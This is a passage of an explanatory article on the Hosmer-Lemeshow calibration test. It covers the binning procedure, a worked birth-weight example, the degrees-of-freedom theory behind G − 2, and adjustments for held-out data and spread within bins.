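# The Hosmer-Lemeshow test of calibration and its extension to several classes

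## What calibration means and why it needs a test

The Hosmer-Lemeshow test checks whether a model's predicted probabilities agree with how often the predicted outcomes occur, a property known as calibration. David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow introduced it in 1980 for logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, and other statisticians later extended it to outcomes with three or more classes. Researchers still report it more than any rival, largely because it comes with their software, according to Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026) in *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers*. However, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, advise against using it at all.

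### Calibration and discrimination

A probabilistic classifier takes the inputs for a case (a patient's age and blood pressure, say) and returns a probability for each class to which the case might belong. With two classes one number is enough: p, the predicted probability of the outcome of interest. Suppose a classifier assigns p = 0.3 to 100 patients. If it is calibrated, about 30 of them have the disease. Calibration requires the same at every other value: among cases with predicted probability p, a fraction p have the outcome. In symbols, with Y = 1 when the outcome occurs and f(X) for the classifier's prediction from the inputs X,

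$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = s) = s \quad \text{for every } s \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Checking calibration takes many cases, because a single patient with p = 0.3 either has the disease or doesn't. Weather forecasters understood this long before anyone trained a classifier. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed eight of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49 per cent, or 53 per cent of them.

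Discrimination, unlike calibration, is the ability to tell the classes apart by giving higher probabilities to cases with the outcome than to cases without it. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. Among all possible pairs of one case with the outcome and one without, the AUC is the share in which the case with the outcome has the higher predicted probability. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Because the AUC depends only on how the cases are ranked, halving every probability predicted by a well-calibrated model would leave its AUC unchanged but ruin its calibration.

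In practice, models that rank patients about equally well can differ in calibration. Van Calster and colleagues describe two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, which other researchers had compared on two million British patients. Their AUCs were 0.771 and 0.776, so NICE Framingham was, if anything, slightly better at ranking, but it overestimated risk. At the customary treatment threshold of 20 per cent, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham 206. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for five kinds of model fitted to 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. All five AUCs fell between 0.81 and 0.84, but in parts of the range a random forest overestimated the probabilities and a support vector machine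 underestimated them.

Conversely, a model that assigned 0.19 to every one of those patients would be calibrated, because about 19 per cent of them did have a clot, but it would be of no use to a doctor. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, prove that a classification problem typically has infinitely many calibrated classifiers, from the ideal one to a constant one like this. So calibration is necessary but not sufficient for a model's probabilities to be the true ones, as Mortier, Bengs and colleagues (2023) stress in *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets*. For example, half of the 100 patients at p = 0.3 might have a true risk of 0.1 and the other half a true risk of 0.5, and the model would still be calibrated because their average risk is 0.3.

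### Calibration with three or more classes

With K classes, the prediction is a list of K probabilities that add up to 1, and "calibrated" can mean three things. Silva Filho and colleagues use the example of a classifier for iris flowers that gives one flower a 70 per cent chance of being setosa, 10 per cent versicolor and 20 per cent virginica. The three meanings differ in what that prediction, (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), should guarantee.

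The least demanding definition, confidence calibration, considers only the highest predicted probability for each flower. Among all flowers for which this probability is 0.7, whichever species is predicted, the classifier should name the right species for 70 per cent. Much of the machine-learning literature uses "calibrated" only in this sense.

Classwise calibration takes each species separately. Among all flowers with a predicted probability of 0.1 for versicolor, however the other 0.9 is divided, 10 per cent should be versicolor. The same must hold for setosa at 0.7, for virginica at 0.2, and for every other value of each:

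$$P(Y = k \mid f_k(X) = s) = s \quad \text{for each class } k \text{ and every } s,$$

where f_k(X) is the predicted probability of class k.

Joint calibration, also called calibration in the strong sense, considers the whole list of predicted probabilities together. Among flowers with exactly the prediction (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), the three species should occur in the proportions 70, 10 and 20 per cent. A classifier that satisfies this for every possible list also satisfies the other two definitions.

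The extra strictness matters when probabilities other than the highest affect a decision. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, imagine a model that grades tumours from 1 to 4. The predictions (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) have the same top probability, so confidence calibration treats them alike. But the second gives twice the chance of a grade 3 or 4 tumour, which might justify a harsher treatment.

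With two classes, classwise and joint calibration both reduce to the definition for a single p, because p fixes 1 − p. Confidence calibration is slightly weaker, although Silva Filho and colleagues and Vaicenavicius and colleagues count it as equivalent too. Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time when it gives 0.7 to the first class and 60 per cent of the time when it gives 0.7 to the second, and does each equally often. Its top class is right 70 per cent of the time overall, as confidence calibration requires, but neither set of predictions is calibrated.

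### Why a calibrated classifier still shows gaps

If 38 of the 100 patients at p = 0.3 have the disease, the classifier is not necessarily miscalibrated. Even if every patient's risk is exactly 0.3, the number of sick patients varies by chance from one group of 100 to the next, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6. Exactly 30 patients would be sick less than 9 per cent of the time, and between 21 and 39 would be sick about 96 per cent of the time.

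A hypothesis test turns this into a rule. It starts from a null hypothesis, here that the classifier is calibrated, and boils the data down to one number, the test statistic, which grows as the observed counts move away from the expected ones. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed. By convention a p-value below 0.05 counts as grounds for rejecting the null hypothesis, which means accepting that a calibrated classifier will fail the test one time in twenty. (The p in "p-value" has nothing to do with the predicted probability p. The clash of notation is unfortunate but universal.)

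Calculating a p-value requires knowing how the statistic behaves when the null hypothesis is true. In that case, the gap divided by its standard deviation approximately follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its square approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Dividing the gap of 8 patients by its standard deviation of 4.6 and squaring the result gives 3.05. The probability of a value at least that large is 0.08, so 38 sick patients is only weak evidence against the null hypothesis. Forty sick patients would give 4.76 and a p-value of 0.03. If all fifteen of the 1920 rain forecasts are treated as 45 per cent, the expected number of rainy outcomes is 6.75, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The eight rainy outcomes are therefore unremarkable, with a p-value around 0.5.

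In practice, a test combines the gaps from many sets of cases. The sum of the squares of d independent standard normal quantities follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, whose mean is also d. The test needs the correct d because a statistic of 12 has a p-value of 0.0005 with one degree of freedom, which is strong evidence of poor calibration, but 0.29 with ten, which is little evidence. When a model is tested on the same data it was fitted to, the degrees of freedom must be reduced, because fitting pulls the predictions towards the observed outcomes and shrinks the gaps.

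### Pearson's test

Logistic regression is the model for which all of this was first worked out. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds is a weighted sum of the inputs,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots$$

and fitting it means choosing the coefficients β that make the observed outcomes most probable. Multinomial logistic regression does the same for K classes. One class serves as a baseline, each of the other K − 1 has its own weighted sum for the logarithm of its probability relative to the baseline, and the K probabilities add up to 1. In both models the weighted sum is an assumption. If the true relation bends where the model is straight, some predicted probabilities will be too high and others too low, which is why statisticians can speak of the "goodness of fit" of a logistic regression and mean much the same thing as calibration.

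The older way to check the fit is Karl Pearson's chi-squared test. It pools cases with identical inputs, known as a covariate pattern. If pattern j contains m_j cases, of which O_j have the outcome, and the model predicts p_j for all of them, then

$$X^2 = \sum_j \frac{(O_j - m_j p_j)^2}{m_j p_j (1 - p_j)}.$$

Each term is the squared, standardised gap from the last example. Suppose a trial gives each of four equally spaced doses of a drug to 100 patients, and someone fits a logistic regression of recovery on dose:

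| Dose | Patients | Predicted p | Expected recoveries | Observed recoveries | Contribution to X² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.288 | 28.8 | 34 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.425 | 42.5 | 35 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.575 | 57.5 | 57 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.712 | 71.2 | 74 | 0.4 |

The sum is 4.0. The degrees of freedom are the number of patterns minus the number of fitted coefficients, 4 − 2 = 2, and the p-value is 0.13. These data give no strong reason to doubt the model.

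Now suppose the researchers record the concentration of the drug in each patient's blood instead of the dose. Hardly any two patients share a value, so the 400 patients form about 400 patterns of one patient each. Statisticians call this sparse data, and the argument for the chi-squared distribution no longer holds. That argument requires enough patients in each pattern for the gap to be approximately normally distributed, and a common rule of thumb is an expected count of at least five. With one patient per pattern, the expected count is p, which is always below one. Recruiting more patients doesn't help, because each new patient adds a new pattern. *The LOGISTIC Procedure*, a manual page for the statistics package SAS, warns that one continuous input is often enough to cause the problem.

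For a single case, the term in X² equals (1 − p)/p if the outcome occurs and p/(1 − p) if it doesn't. At p = 0.5 both are 1, so the outcome makes no difference. A logistic regression with no inputs, which predicts the overall observed frequency for everybody, always yields X² = n, the number of cases, however much the true risks differ from patient to patient. If the predictions are correct, each term has mean 1, the same as the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, but its variance is (1 − 2p)²/(p(1 − p)), while that distribution has variance 2. The true variance is below 2 for p between roughly 0.21 and 0.79, and is about 47 for p = 0.02.

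So the p-value can be too low or too high, depending on where the predictions lie. Ebrahim and El-Kotory warn that the classical tests can reject good models when data are sparse. Ebrahim (2026) found the opposite error in a pilot simulation in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms*. He generated outcomes from a curved relation and fitted a straight one, 500 times at each of several sample sizes between 50 and 500. Pearson's test had zero power to detect the wrong model at any of these sizes.

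In *A Comparison of Goodness-of-Fit Tests for the Logistic Regression Model*, Hosmer, Hosmer and colleagues (1997) modelled the risk of low birth weight in 189 births at a Massachusetts hospital, using the mother's age, weight, race and smoking. Software reported a Pearson statistic of X² = 180.8 on 183 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of 0.53. They call this p-value "meaningless" because every expected count was below one, even though it appears to show an excellent fit. They attribute the problem to the distribution that packages use to compute the p-value, not to the statistic itself. When they used a mean and variance suited to ungrouped data, Pearson's statistic detected moderate curvature more than half the time with 100 cases.

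That repair keeps the statistic and replaces its reference distribution. In 1980, Hosmer and Lemeshow had instead changed the pooling. A model gives each case a single predicted probability, however many inputs it has and however finely they are measured, so cases with similar probabilities can share a bin even when no two have the same inputs. Ten equally filled bins would hold about 19 of the 189 births each, and a larger sample would put more cases in each bin without adding bins. In *A review of goodness of fit statistics*, written for epidemiologists, Lemeshow and Hosmer (1982) compared the statistics then available, recommended one, and illustrated its calculation with data on deaths in intensive care. Under the new pooling, cases in the same bin no longer share one value of p, and the bin edges depend on the fitted model, so Pearson's count of patterns minus coefficients no longer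 gives the degrees of freedom.

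## The two-class test step by step

For each case, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test needs only the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. So although Hosmer and Lemeshow designed the test for logistic regression, analysts can use it on any model that predicts probabilities, as Barbini, Cevenini and colleagues (2007) point out in *A comparative analysis of predictive models of morbidity in intensive care unit*. They add that the usual version may be less appropriate for scoring systems, which produce only a few distinct predictions.

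### The procedure

1. Compute the predicted probability p for each of the n cases.
2. Sort the cases from the lowest p to the highest.
3. Cut the sorted list into G bins of about n/G cases each. G is usually 10, and Hosmer and Lemeshow call the resulting bins "deciles of risk".
4. In each bin g, count the cases that had the outcome. This is the observed count, O_g. Then add up the predicted probabilities in the bin to get the expected count, E_g. (A case with p = 0.2 adds 0.2 to it, because five such cases should produce one outcome on average.)
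5. Measure the gap between O_g and E_g in each bin, scale it, and add up the results over all bins.
6. Look up how often a chi-squared distribution with G − 2 degrees of freedom, a number that Hosmer and Lemeshow settled by simulation, produces a value at least as large as this sum. That is the p-value.

Step 3 leaves some choices open, because n is rarely a multiple of G and several cases may share a prediction. These choices can change the p-value. According to the manual page *estat gof*, Stata, a widely used statistics package, keeps all cases with the same prediction in the same bin. It closes the first bin at the lowest prediction that brings the cumulative count up to n/G, the second at the lowest that brings it up to 2n/G, and so on. SAS uses a different rule, described in *The Hosmer-Lemeshow Goodness-of-Fit Test*. It rounds n/10 to get a target size and adds a block of identical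 cases to an unfilled bin if at least half the block fits. If the last bin ends up with no more than half the target, SAS merges it with the one before.

When a model makes only a few distinct predictions, the cases can't be divided into equal bins. One of the models in Stata's manual predicts low birth weight from the mother's race, whether she smoked, and whether she had an irritable uterus. Only 11 combinations of these inputs occur among the 189 births, and each covers between three and 47 births. For such a model, Pearson's test on the combinations themselves may be the better choice.

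### The formula

A bin has two kinds of cases, those with the outcome and those without. If it contains n_g cases, the observed and expected counts of the second kind are n_g − O_g and n_g − E_g. The statistic is Pearson's chi-squared for the whole table of two rows and G columns, with one term for each kind:

$$\hat{C} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \left[ \frac{(O_g - E_g)^2}{E_g} + \frac{\big((n_g - O_g) - (n_g - E_g)\big)^2}{n_g - E_g} \right]$$

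In the second numerator n_g cancels, which leaves (E_g − O_g)², the same as the first numerator. This makes sense, since one extra case with the outcome means one fewer without it. So the squared gap is a common factor:

$$(O_g - E_g)^2 \left[ \frac{1}{E_g} + \frac{1}{n_g - E_g} \right] = (O_g - E_g)^2 \, \frac{n_g}{E_g (n_g - E_g)}$$

Now write p̄_g for the mean prediction in the bin, so that E_g = n_g p̄_g and n_g − E_g = n_g(1 − p̄_g). Substituting these gives the form that SAS and many papers print, with a single term per bin:

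$$\hat{C} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \frac{(O_g - E_g)^2}{n_g \, \bar{p}_g (1 - \bar{p}_g)}$$

The denominator is the variance that O_g would have if every case in the bin had the same probability, p̄_g. Each term is therefore a squared, standardised gap, as in Pearson's test on covariate patterns. But the predictions within a bin differ a little, so the true variance is smaller than the denominator by the sum of (p − p̄_g)² over the bin. The difference is usually slight, and is less than 3 per cent in a bin whose predictions are spread evenly from 0.59 to 0.84. Ebrahim and El-Kotory describe a later variant by Pigeon and Heyse that rescales each bin's term to allow for this difference.

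### A worked example

Stata's manual applies the test to the 189 Massachusetts births that Hosmer and colleagues used to show what goes wrong with Pearson's test. The outcome is a birth weight below 2,500 grams, which occurred in 59 of the births. The manual's model adds three inputs to the one Hosmer and colleagues used: earlier premature labours, high blood pressure and uterine irritability. The following table shows the results with ten bins.

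| Bin | Highest p | Births | Observed low weight | Expected low weight | Expected normal weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0827 | 19 | 0 | 1.18 | 17.82 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0.1276 | 19 | 2 | 2.03 | 16.97 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.2015 | 19 | 6 | 3.17 | 15.83 | 3.03 |
| 4 | 0.2432 | 19 | 1 | 4.30 | 14.70 | 3.27 |
| 5 | 0.2792 | 19 | 7 | 4.89 | 14.11 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 0.3138 | 19 | 7 | 5.64 | 13.36 | 0.47 |
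| 7 | 0.3872 | 19 | 6 | 6.54 | 12.46 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.4828 | 19 | 7 | 8.18 | 10.82 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.5941 | 19 | 10 | 10.31 | 8.69 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.8391 | 18 | 13 | 12.76 | 5.24 | 0.02 |

In bin 3, the gap is 6 − 3.17 = 2.83, and its square is 8.01. The mean prediction is 3.17/19 = 0.167, so the denominator is 19 × 0.167 × 0.833 = 2.64, and the contribution is 8.01/2.64 = 3.03. The two-term formula gives 8.01/3.17 = 2.53 for the low-weight births and 8.01/15.83 = 0.51 for the others, which add up to the same contribution apart from rounding.

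The last column adds up to 9.67. Stata, which doesn't round the expected counts, reports 9.65. A common mistake is to use only the first of the two terms, (O_g − E_g)²/E_g, and leave out the births of normal weight, which would give 7.7 here.

With ten bins there are 8 degrees of freedom. For this number the p-value has a simple closed form. If x is the statistic and h = x/2,

$$P(\chi^2_8 \ge x) = e^{-h}\left(1 + h + \frac{h^2}{2} + \frac{h^3}{6}\right)$$

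and x = 9.65 gives 0.29. A well-calibrated model would produce a statistic this large more than a quarter of the time. To reach the conventional threshold of 0.05, the statistic would have to be 15.5.

Bins 3 and 4 contribute 6.3 of the total, about two thirds, and their errors run in opposite directions. In bin 3 the model's average predicted risk of low birth weight was 17 per cent, and 32 per cent of the babies had it. In bin 4 the prediction was 23 per cent, and only 5 per cent had it. The two bins together have 7 low-weight births, close to the expected 7.47. If the true risk followed a differently shaped curve from the model's, we would expect neighbouring bins to err in the same direction, so this pattern looks more like chance. The statistic can't distinguish the two situations, because squaring removes the sign of each gap and the order of the bins doesn't affect the sum.

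The expected low-weight births add up to 59, the number observed. Fitting a logistic regression with an intercept forces these totals to agree on the data used for fitting, so the gaps between observed and expected counts always sum to zero across the bins, even when the model fits poorly.

Hosmer and colleagues recommend looking at the table because it shows all this and the p-value doesn't. They also note that doctors and other subject specialists find the table easy to understand. In their own smaller model, it showed more low-weight babies than expected in the seventh bin.

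### Small expected counts

Pooling makes the expected counts larger than in Pearson's test on sparse data, but some can still be too small for the chi-squared approximation. The expected number of low-weight births in bin 1 is 1.18. Two such births would have added 0.6 to the statistic, three would have added 3.0, and four 7.2, so one more low-weight birth can add several points. If all 19 births in the bin had the same risk, four or more would be low-weight nearly 3 per cent of the time, but a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom reaches 7.2 only 0.7 per cent of the time.

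Each of the first five bins breaks the rule of thumb that expected counts should be at least 5. In the 1950s, William Cochran proposed a looser rule that allows expected counts as low as 1, as long as no more than about one in five is below 5. The table narrowly fails this rule too, since five of its 20 expected counts are below 5.

Cochran never explained where his rule came from, but it has held up well. Kroonenberg and Verbeek (2018), in *The Tale of Cochran's Rule*, checked it on 1.3 million small tables by computing exact probabilities. Cochran wanted the actual chance of rejection to be between 4 and 6 per cent when the nominal chance was 5 per cent. It generally was, except in tables of two rows and three columns, where the range was closer to 3 to 7 per cent. These were tests of whether two classifications are independent, in tables no larger than two by five, so they support the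 rule for the Hosmer-Lemeshow test only by analogy.

Software may not warn users about low expected counts. None of the packages examined for *A cautionary note about assessing the fit of logistic regression models* did. Stata's manual now advises using fewer bins if some hold few cases, and fewer bins also help when the outcome is rare. Merging the ten bins above in pairs leaves only one of the ten expected counts below 5, at 3.21, and raises the p-value to 0.49.

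### Fixed cutpoints

Hosmer and Lemeshow also proposed cutting the probability scale at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, instead of putting equal numbers of cases in each bin. The formula stays the same. Statisticians write Ĉ ("C-hat") for the statistic with equal-frequency bins and Ĥ ("H-hat") for the one with fixed cutpoints.

Fixed cutpoints are easier to explain and stay the same from one dataset to the next, but they can leave some bins crowded and others empty. In the example, at least 38 births have predictions between 0.2 and 0.3. The four intervals above 0.6 contain at most 18 in total, and the last contains none. Each empty bin has to be dropped, which removes one degree of freedom. For the smaller model of Hosmer and colleagues, Stata's Ĉ was 12.59 with 8 degrees of freedom (p = 0.13), while Ĥ was 6.70 with 6 (p = 0.35).

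Barbini and colleagues report that analysts generally prefer Ĉ because it avoids empty bins. There is some evidence that it also detects curvature better. When Hosmer and colleagues simulated a moderately curved relation and fitted a straight one, Ĉ rejected the model 53 per cent of the time with 100 cases, and Ĥ only 7 per cent. With 500 cases the figures were 97 and 77 per cent. Ĥ did slightly better when the inputs were right but the true probabilities followed a curve other than the logistic one. With 500 cases, it rejected the model 28 to 35 per cent of the time, against 22 to 30 per cent for Ĉ.

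An author who reports "the Hosmer-Lemeshow test" probably means Ĉ, because most packages compute it, but it is often impossible to be sure. Of the 82 evaluations that reported calibration in the systematic review *Performance of critical care prognostic scoring systems in low and middle-income countries*, 21 gave only Ĉ, nine only Ĥ, and 17 both, while 35 didn't specify which statistic they used.

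### What a high p-value means

The test found no evidence of misfit for the 189 births, but this does not show that the model fits. The p-value of 0.29 means that a calibrated model would produce a statistic of 9.65 or more about 29% of the time, and many moderately miscalibrated models would often produce a similar statistic.

Researchers often treat failing to reject the null hypothesis as accepting it. *The prognostic value of DIC score combined with lactate*, a study of patients with cirrhosis and internal bleeding, states that p > 0.05 "indicates acceptance of the null hypothesis". One of its models for predicting death happens to have the same test statistic as the birth-weight model, 9.65 with 8 degrees of freedom.

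The birth-weight data show why this reading is unsafe. Hosmer and colleagues found that their smaller model fitted better once they let the effect of the mother's weight depend on her age and on whether she smoked. Ebrahim and El-Kotory refitted the model without these interactions to 188 of the births, and it still passed the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, with p = 0.26. This isn't conclusive, since Hosmer and colleagues warned that the interactions might reflect overfitting, in which a model adapts to chance features of the data.

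A second, more troubling example in Stata's manual splits the births at random and fits the larger model to 94 of them. On those 94 the model passes the test, with a statistic of 5.64 and a p-value of 0.69. On the other 95 the statistic is 29.30 and the p-value is 0.0011, with ten degrees of freedom because these births were not used in the fitting. Three of the expected counts for these 95 births are below 1, so the exact p-value is not very reliable, but the misfit is clear without it. Among the 57 births with the lowest predictions, 15 babies had low weight and the model expected 6.6, a gap of more than three standard deviations. In the top bin, 4 had low weight and the model expected 7.3. Predictions that are too low at the bottom and too high at the top are typical of overfitting, which is a real risk when a model with nine coefficients is fitted to 94 births.

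## Where the degrees of freedom come from

Pearson's rule sets the degrees of freedom to the number of patterns minus the number of fitted coefficients, but software uses a different number for the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. The birth-weight model has nine coefficients and the test has ten bins, so Pearson's rule would leave one degree of freedom. A statistic of 9.65 would then have a p-value of 0.002, and the test would reject the model. Stata uses eight degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.29, so the model passes.

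### Why Pearson's rule does not carry over

The rule assumes that the analyst chose the cells before seeing the data and estimated the coefficients from the cell counts. Fitting then makes the expected counts as close to the observed counts as the coefficients allow, and each coefficient removes exactly one independent way the two could differ.

Neither assumption holds here. Logistic regression fits the 189 individual births, not the ten bin counts. The coefficient for smoking, for example, comes from comparing mothers who smoked with mothers who didn't. Many of them fall in the same bin, so this coefficient may do little to bring the expected bin totals closer to the observed ones, and it removes only a fraction of a degree of freedom. The bins also depend on the fit, because a new sample would change the coefficients, predictions and bin edges, and some births would change bins.

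Chernoff and Lehmann described the first problem in 1954, for cells fixed in advance. In 1975, Moore and Spruill published a general theory that also covers the second problem, and Hosmer and Lemeshow built on it.

### The limit behind G − 2

Surjanovic, Lockhart and Loughin (2020), in *A Generalized Hosmer-Lemeshow Goodness-of-Fit Test*, restate the 1980 result. Let d be the number of fitted coefficients, including the intercept. If the model is correct and G is greater than d (a condition that later writers sometimes forget to mention), then in large samples

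$$\hat{C} \;\to\; \chi^2_{G-d} + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \lambda_j \, \chi^2_{1,j}$$

where each χ²₁,ⱼ is a separate chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. The first part is what Pearson's rule would give. The second part restores what the rule wrongly takes away. Each weight λ_j lies between 0 and 1, and is the fraction of a degree of freedom that survives the fitting.

The weights depend on the true coefficients and the distribution of the inputs, so they differ from study to study, and no single table of p-values works for all of them. Hosmer and Lemeshow therefore ran simulations and found that, in various settings, the weighted sum behaved much like a chi-squared variable with d − 2 degrees of freedom. Adding the two parts gives (G − d) + (d − 2) = G − 2. In the birth-weight model, the first part contributes one degree of freedom and the nine weighted terms contribute about seven. Because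 d cancels, a test with ten bins has eight degrees of freedom whether the model has three coefficients or nine.

Nothing in the formula singles out the number 2, but the way logistic regression works makes it plausible. At the fitted coefficients, the differences between outcomes and predictions satisfy one equation per coefficient:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - p_i)\, x_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{for every input } j,$$

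with x = 1 for the intercept. The intercept's equation is what makes the bin gaps sum to zero, and it costs one degree of freedom. Now multiply each equation by its own coefficient and add them all up. The result is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - p_i)\, \eta_i = 0,$$

where η_i is the log odds that the model predicts for case i. Cases in the same bin have similar log odds, so this is nearly a second restriction on the bin gaps: weighted by each bin's log odds, they must also sum to about zero. In the birth-weight table the weighted sum comes to 0.2. For calibrated predictions from a model fitted to other births, it would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 6.

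The remaining d − 2 equations concern differences between cases in the same bin, such as a heavy smoker and a light non-smoker with the same predicted risk. If those differences average out within each bin, the equations hardly restrict the bin gaps, and about G − 2 degrees of freedom remain.

According to Hosmer and colleagues, the 1980 simulations supported G − 2 degrees of freedom for both Ĉ and Ĥ, provided that the logistic model was correct and the expected counts were large in every cell. They checked this again in 1997 in nine situations, six with one input and three with three inputs, drawing the inputs from uniform, normal and skewed distributions. In one situation the true probabilities typically ran from 0.31 to 0.69. In another, half were below about 0.06 and the highest was near 0.97. For each situation they generated samples of 100 and of 500 cases, drawing each case's outcome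 at random according to its true probability. They then fitted the correct model and ran the test at the 5 per cent level, and repeated all of this 500 times.

Across the 18 combinations of situation and sample size, Ĉ rejected the correct model between 3.2 and 6.4 per cent of the time. With 500 repetitions, chance can shift a rate by about two percentage points either way, so these rates are consistent with 5 per cent. The rates for Ĥ varied more, from 1.6 to 9.4 per cent.

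Two other simulation studies broadly agree. In *Evaluation of the Hosmer-Lemeshow global goodness-of-fit statistic*, Petersen ran 500 regressions in each of 23 situations, varying the number of cases, the number and type of inputs, and how strongly the inputs depended on one another. The statistic was adequate for significance testing in most of the situations. In *A Comparison of the Hosmer-Lemeshow, Pigeon-Heyse, and Tsiatis Goodness-of-fit Tests*, Canary, Blizzard and colleagues (2017) found that the statistic followed its usual reference distribution when they binned cases by predicted probability. When they grouped cases by their inputs instead, its distribution changed with the number of inputs and the choice of groups. This fits the argument above, since the second restriction depends on each bin holding cases with similar predictions.

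### Held-out data

If the test cases were not used to fit the model, no equations tie their outcomes to the predictions, so the gap in one bin does not restrict the gap in another. When the classifier is calibrated, each of the G terms has an expected value of about 1, and the statistic has G degrees of freedom. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2023) gives G degrees of freedom for a sample that was not used for fitting and G − 2 for one that was.

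The number of degrees of freedom can change the result of the test. With ten bins, a statistic of 16 has a p-value of 0.042 on eight degrees of freedom and 0.100 on ten. At the 5 per cent level, an analyst who mistakenly uses eight on held-out data will reject calibration when the statistic exceeds 15.5 instead of 18.3, and a perfectly calibrated classifier will fail the test 11.5 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5.

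This matters most in machine learning, where researchers usually evaluate a classifier on held-out data. Software written for logistic regression often assumes that the model was fitted to the same data it is being tested on. Solymos's documentation for *hoslem.test*, a popular R function, gives the degrees of freedom as G − 2. The function takes only the outcomes, the predictions and the number of bins, so its inputs don't show whether the model was fitted to those cases. SAS's *The HPLOGISTIC Procedure* also gives G − 2 as the default, but the DFREDUCE option lets users subtract a different number.

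The tutorial *Prediction model* (Missing Data Solutions, 2021) shows how easily the default can go unnoticed. It applies hoslem.test to predictions for an external dataset and reports a statistic of 23.991 with eight degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.0023. With the appropriate ten degrees of freedom, the p-value would be 0.0076. The conclusion is the same in this case because the misfit is large.

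The tutorial also warns against recalibrating the predictions on the external data before testing them. If an analyst re-estimates an intercept and a slope for the predicted log odds on the new cases, the adjusted predictions must satisfy the same two equations that removed two degrees of freedom in the original fit, so the count returns to about G − 2. More importantly, the test then assesses the adjusted predictions, and the adjustment has already removed any error in the overall level or spread of the original ones.

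### Spread within a bin

Differences between the predictions in a bin lower the statistic even when every prediction is exactly right.

Suppose the predictions are correct and the data are held out, so that fitting plays no part. The outcome of a case with probability p has variance p(1 − p), and the variance of the observed count O_g is the sum of these over the bin. Let v_g be the variance of the predictions within the bin, that is, the average of (p − p̄_g)². Then

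$$\operatorname{Var}(O_g) = \sum_{i \in g} p_i(1 - p_i) = n_g\big[\bar{p}_g(1 - \bar{p}_g) - v_g\big].$$

The statistic's denominator leaves out v_g, so the expected contribution of the bin is

$$E\left[\frac{(O_g - E_g)^2}{n_g \bar{p}_g(1 - \bar{p}_g)}\right] = 1 - \frac{v_g}{\bar{p}_g(1 - \bar{p}_g)}.$$

If half the cases in a bin have a predicted probability of 0.1 and half have 0.5, the mean prediction is 0.3 and every prediction is 0.2 away from it, so v_g = 0.04. The bin's expected contribution is 1 − 0.04/0.21 = 0.81. On held-out data, a statistic summed over ten such bins would average 8.1 but have ten nominal degrees of freedom, so the test would reject too rarely.

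Ten equally filled bins are usually much narrower than that. If the predictions are spread evenly within each bin of the birth-weight table, the total loss over all ten bins is only about 0.05. Strictly, the loss also affects the limiting formula above, because its terms have a weight of exactly 1 only if every case in a bin has the same probability. The loss can be substantial when the outcome is rare and the model gives a few cases a high probability, because the top bin then covers much of the probability scale. If nine tenths of the cases in that bin have p = 0.05 and one tenth have p = 0.8, the bin's expected contribution is only 0.54.

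Pigeon and Heyse (1999), in *An Improved Goodness of Fit Statistic for Probability Prediction Models*, proposed the rescaled statistic mentioned earlier, for models with two or more outcomes. The factor needed in each bin is the variance that the ordinary formula assumes, divided by the correct one:

$$\frac{\bar{p}_g(1 - \bar{p}_g)}{\bar{p}_g(1 - \bar{p}_g) - v_g}.$$

In the bin split between 0.1 and 0.5, the factor is 0.21/0.17 ≈ 1.24, which brings the expected contribution back to 1. When the predictions in a bin are nearly equal, the factor is close to 1, so the correction has almost no effect.

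Pigeon and Heyse supported their reference distribution with simulations, but Canary and colleagues later found that the adjusted statistic did not follow it when they used deciles of risk, while the original statistic followed its own. The correction fixes the variance within each bin but does not account for the restrictions that fitting places on the bins, so it does not settle how many degrees of freedom to subtract. In most cases the bins are narrow enough that the correction is unnecessary.

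### Many coefficients and repeated inputs

The case for G − 2 degrees of freedom depends on the assumption that inputs unrelated to the predicted risk average out within each bin. This is reasonable when each bin holds many different combinations of inputs, but doubtful when the data contain only a few, as when an experimenter runs ten trials under each of 50 conditions.

Surjanovic and Loughin (2021), in *Improving the Hosmer-Lemeshow Goodness-of-Fit Test in Large Models with Replicated Trials*, tested this. They generated 500 cases from a correct logistic model and varied the number of coefficients from 2 to 25. These cases had either 500 distinct combinations of inputs, 100 combinations with five cases each, or 50 with ten cases each. They kept nearly all the true probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, so that small expected counts couldn't explain the results, and repeated every setting 10,000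 times.

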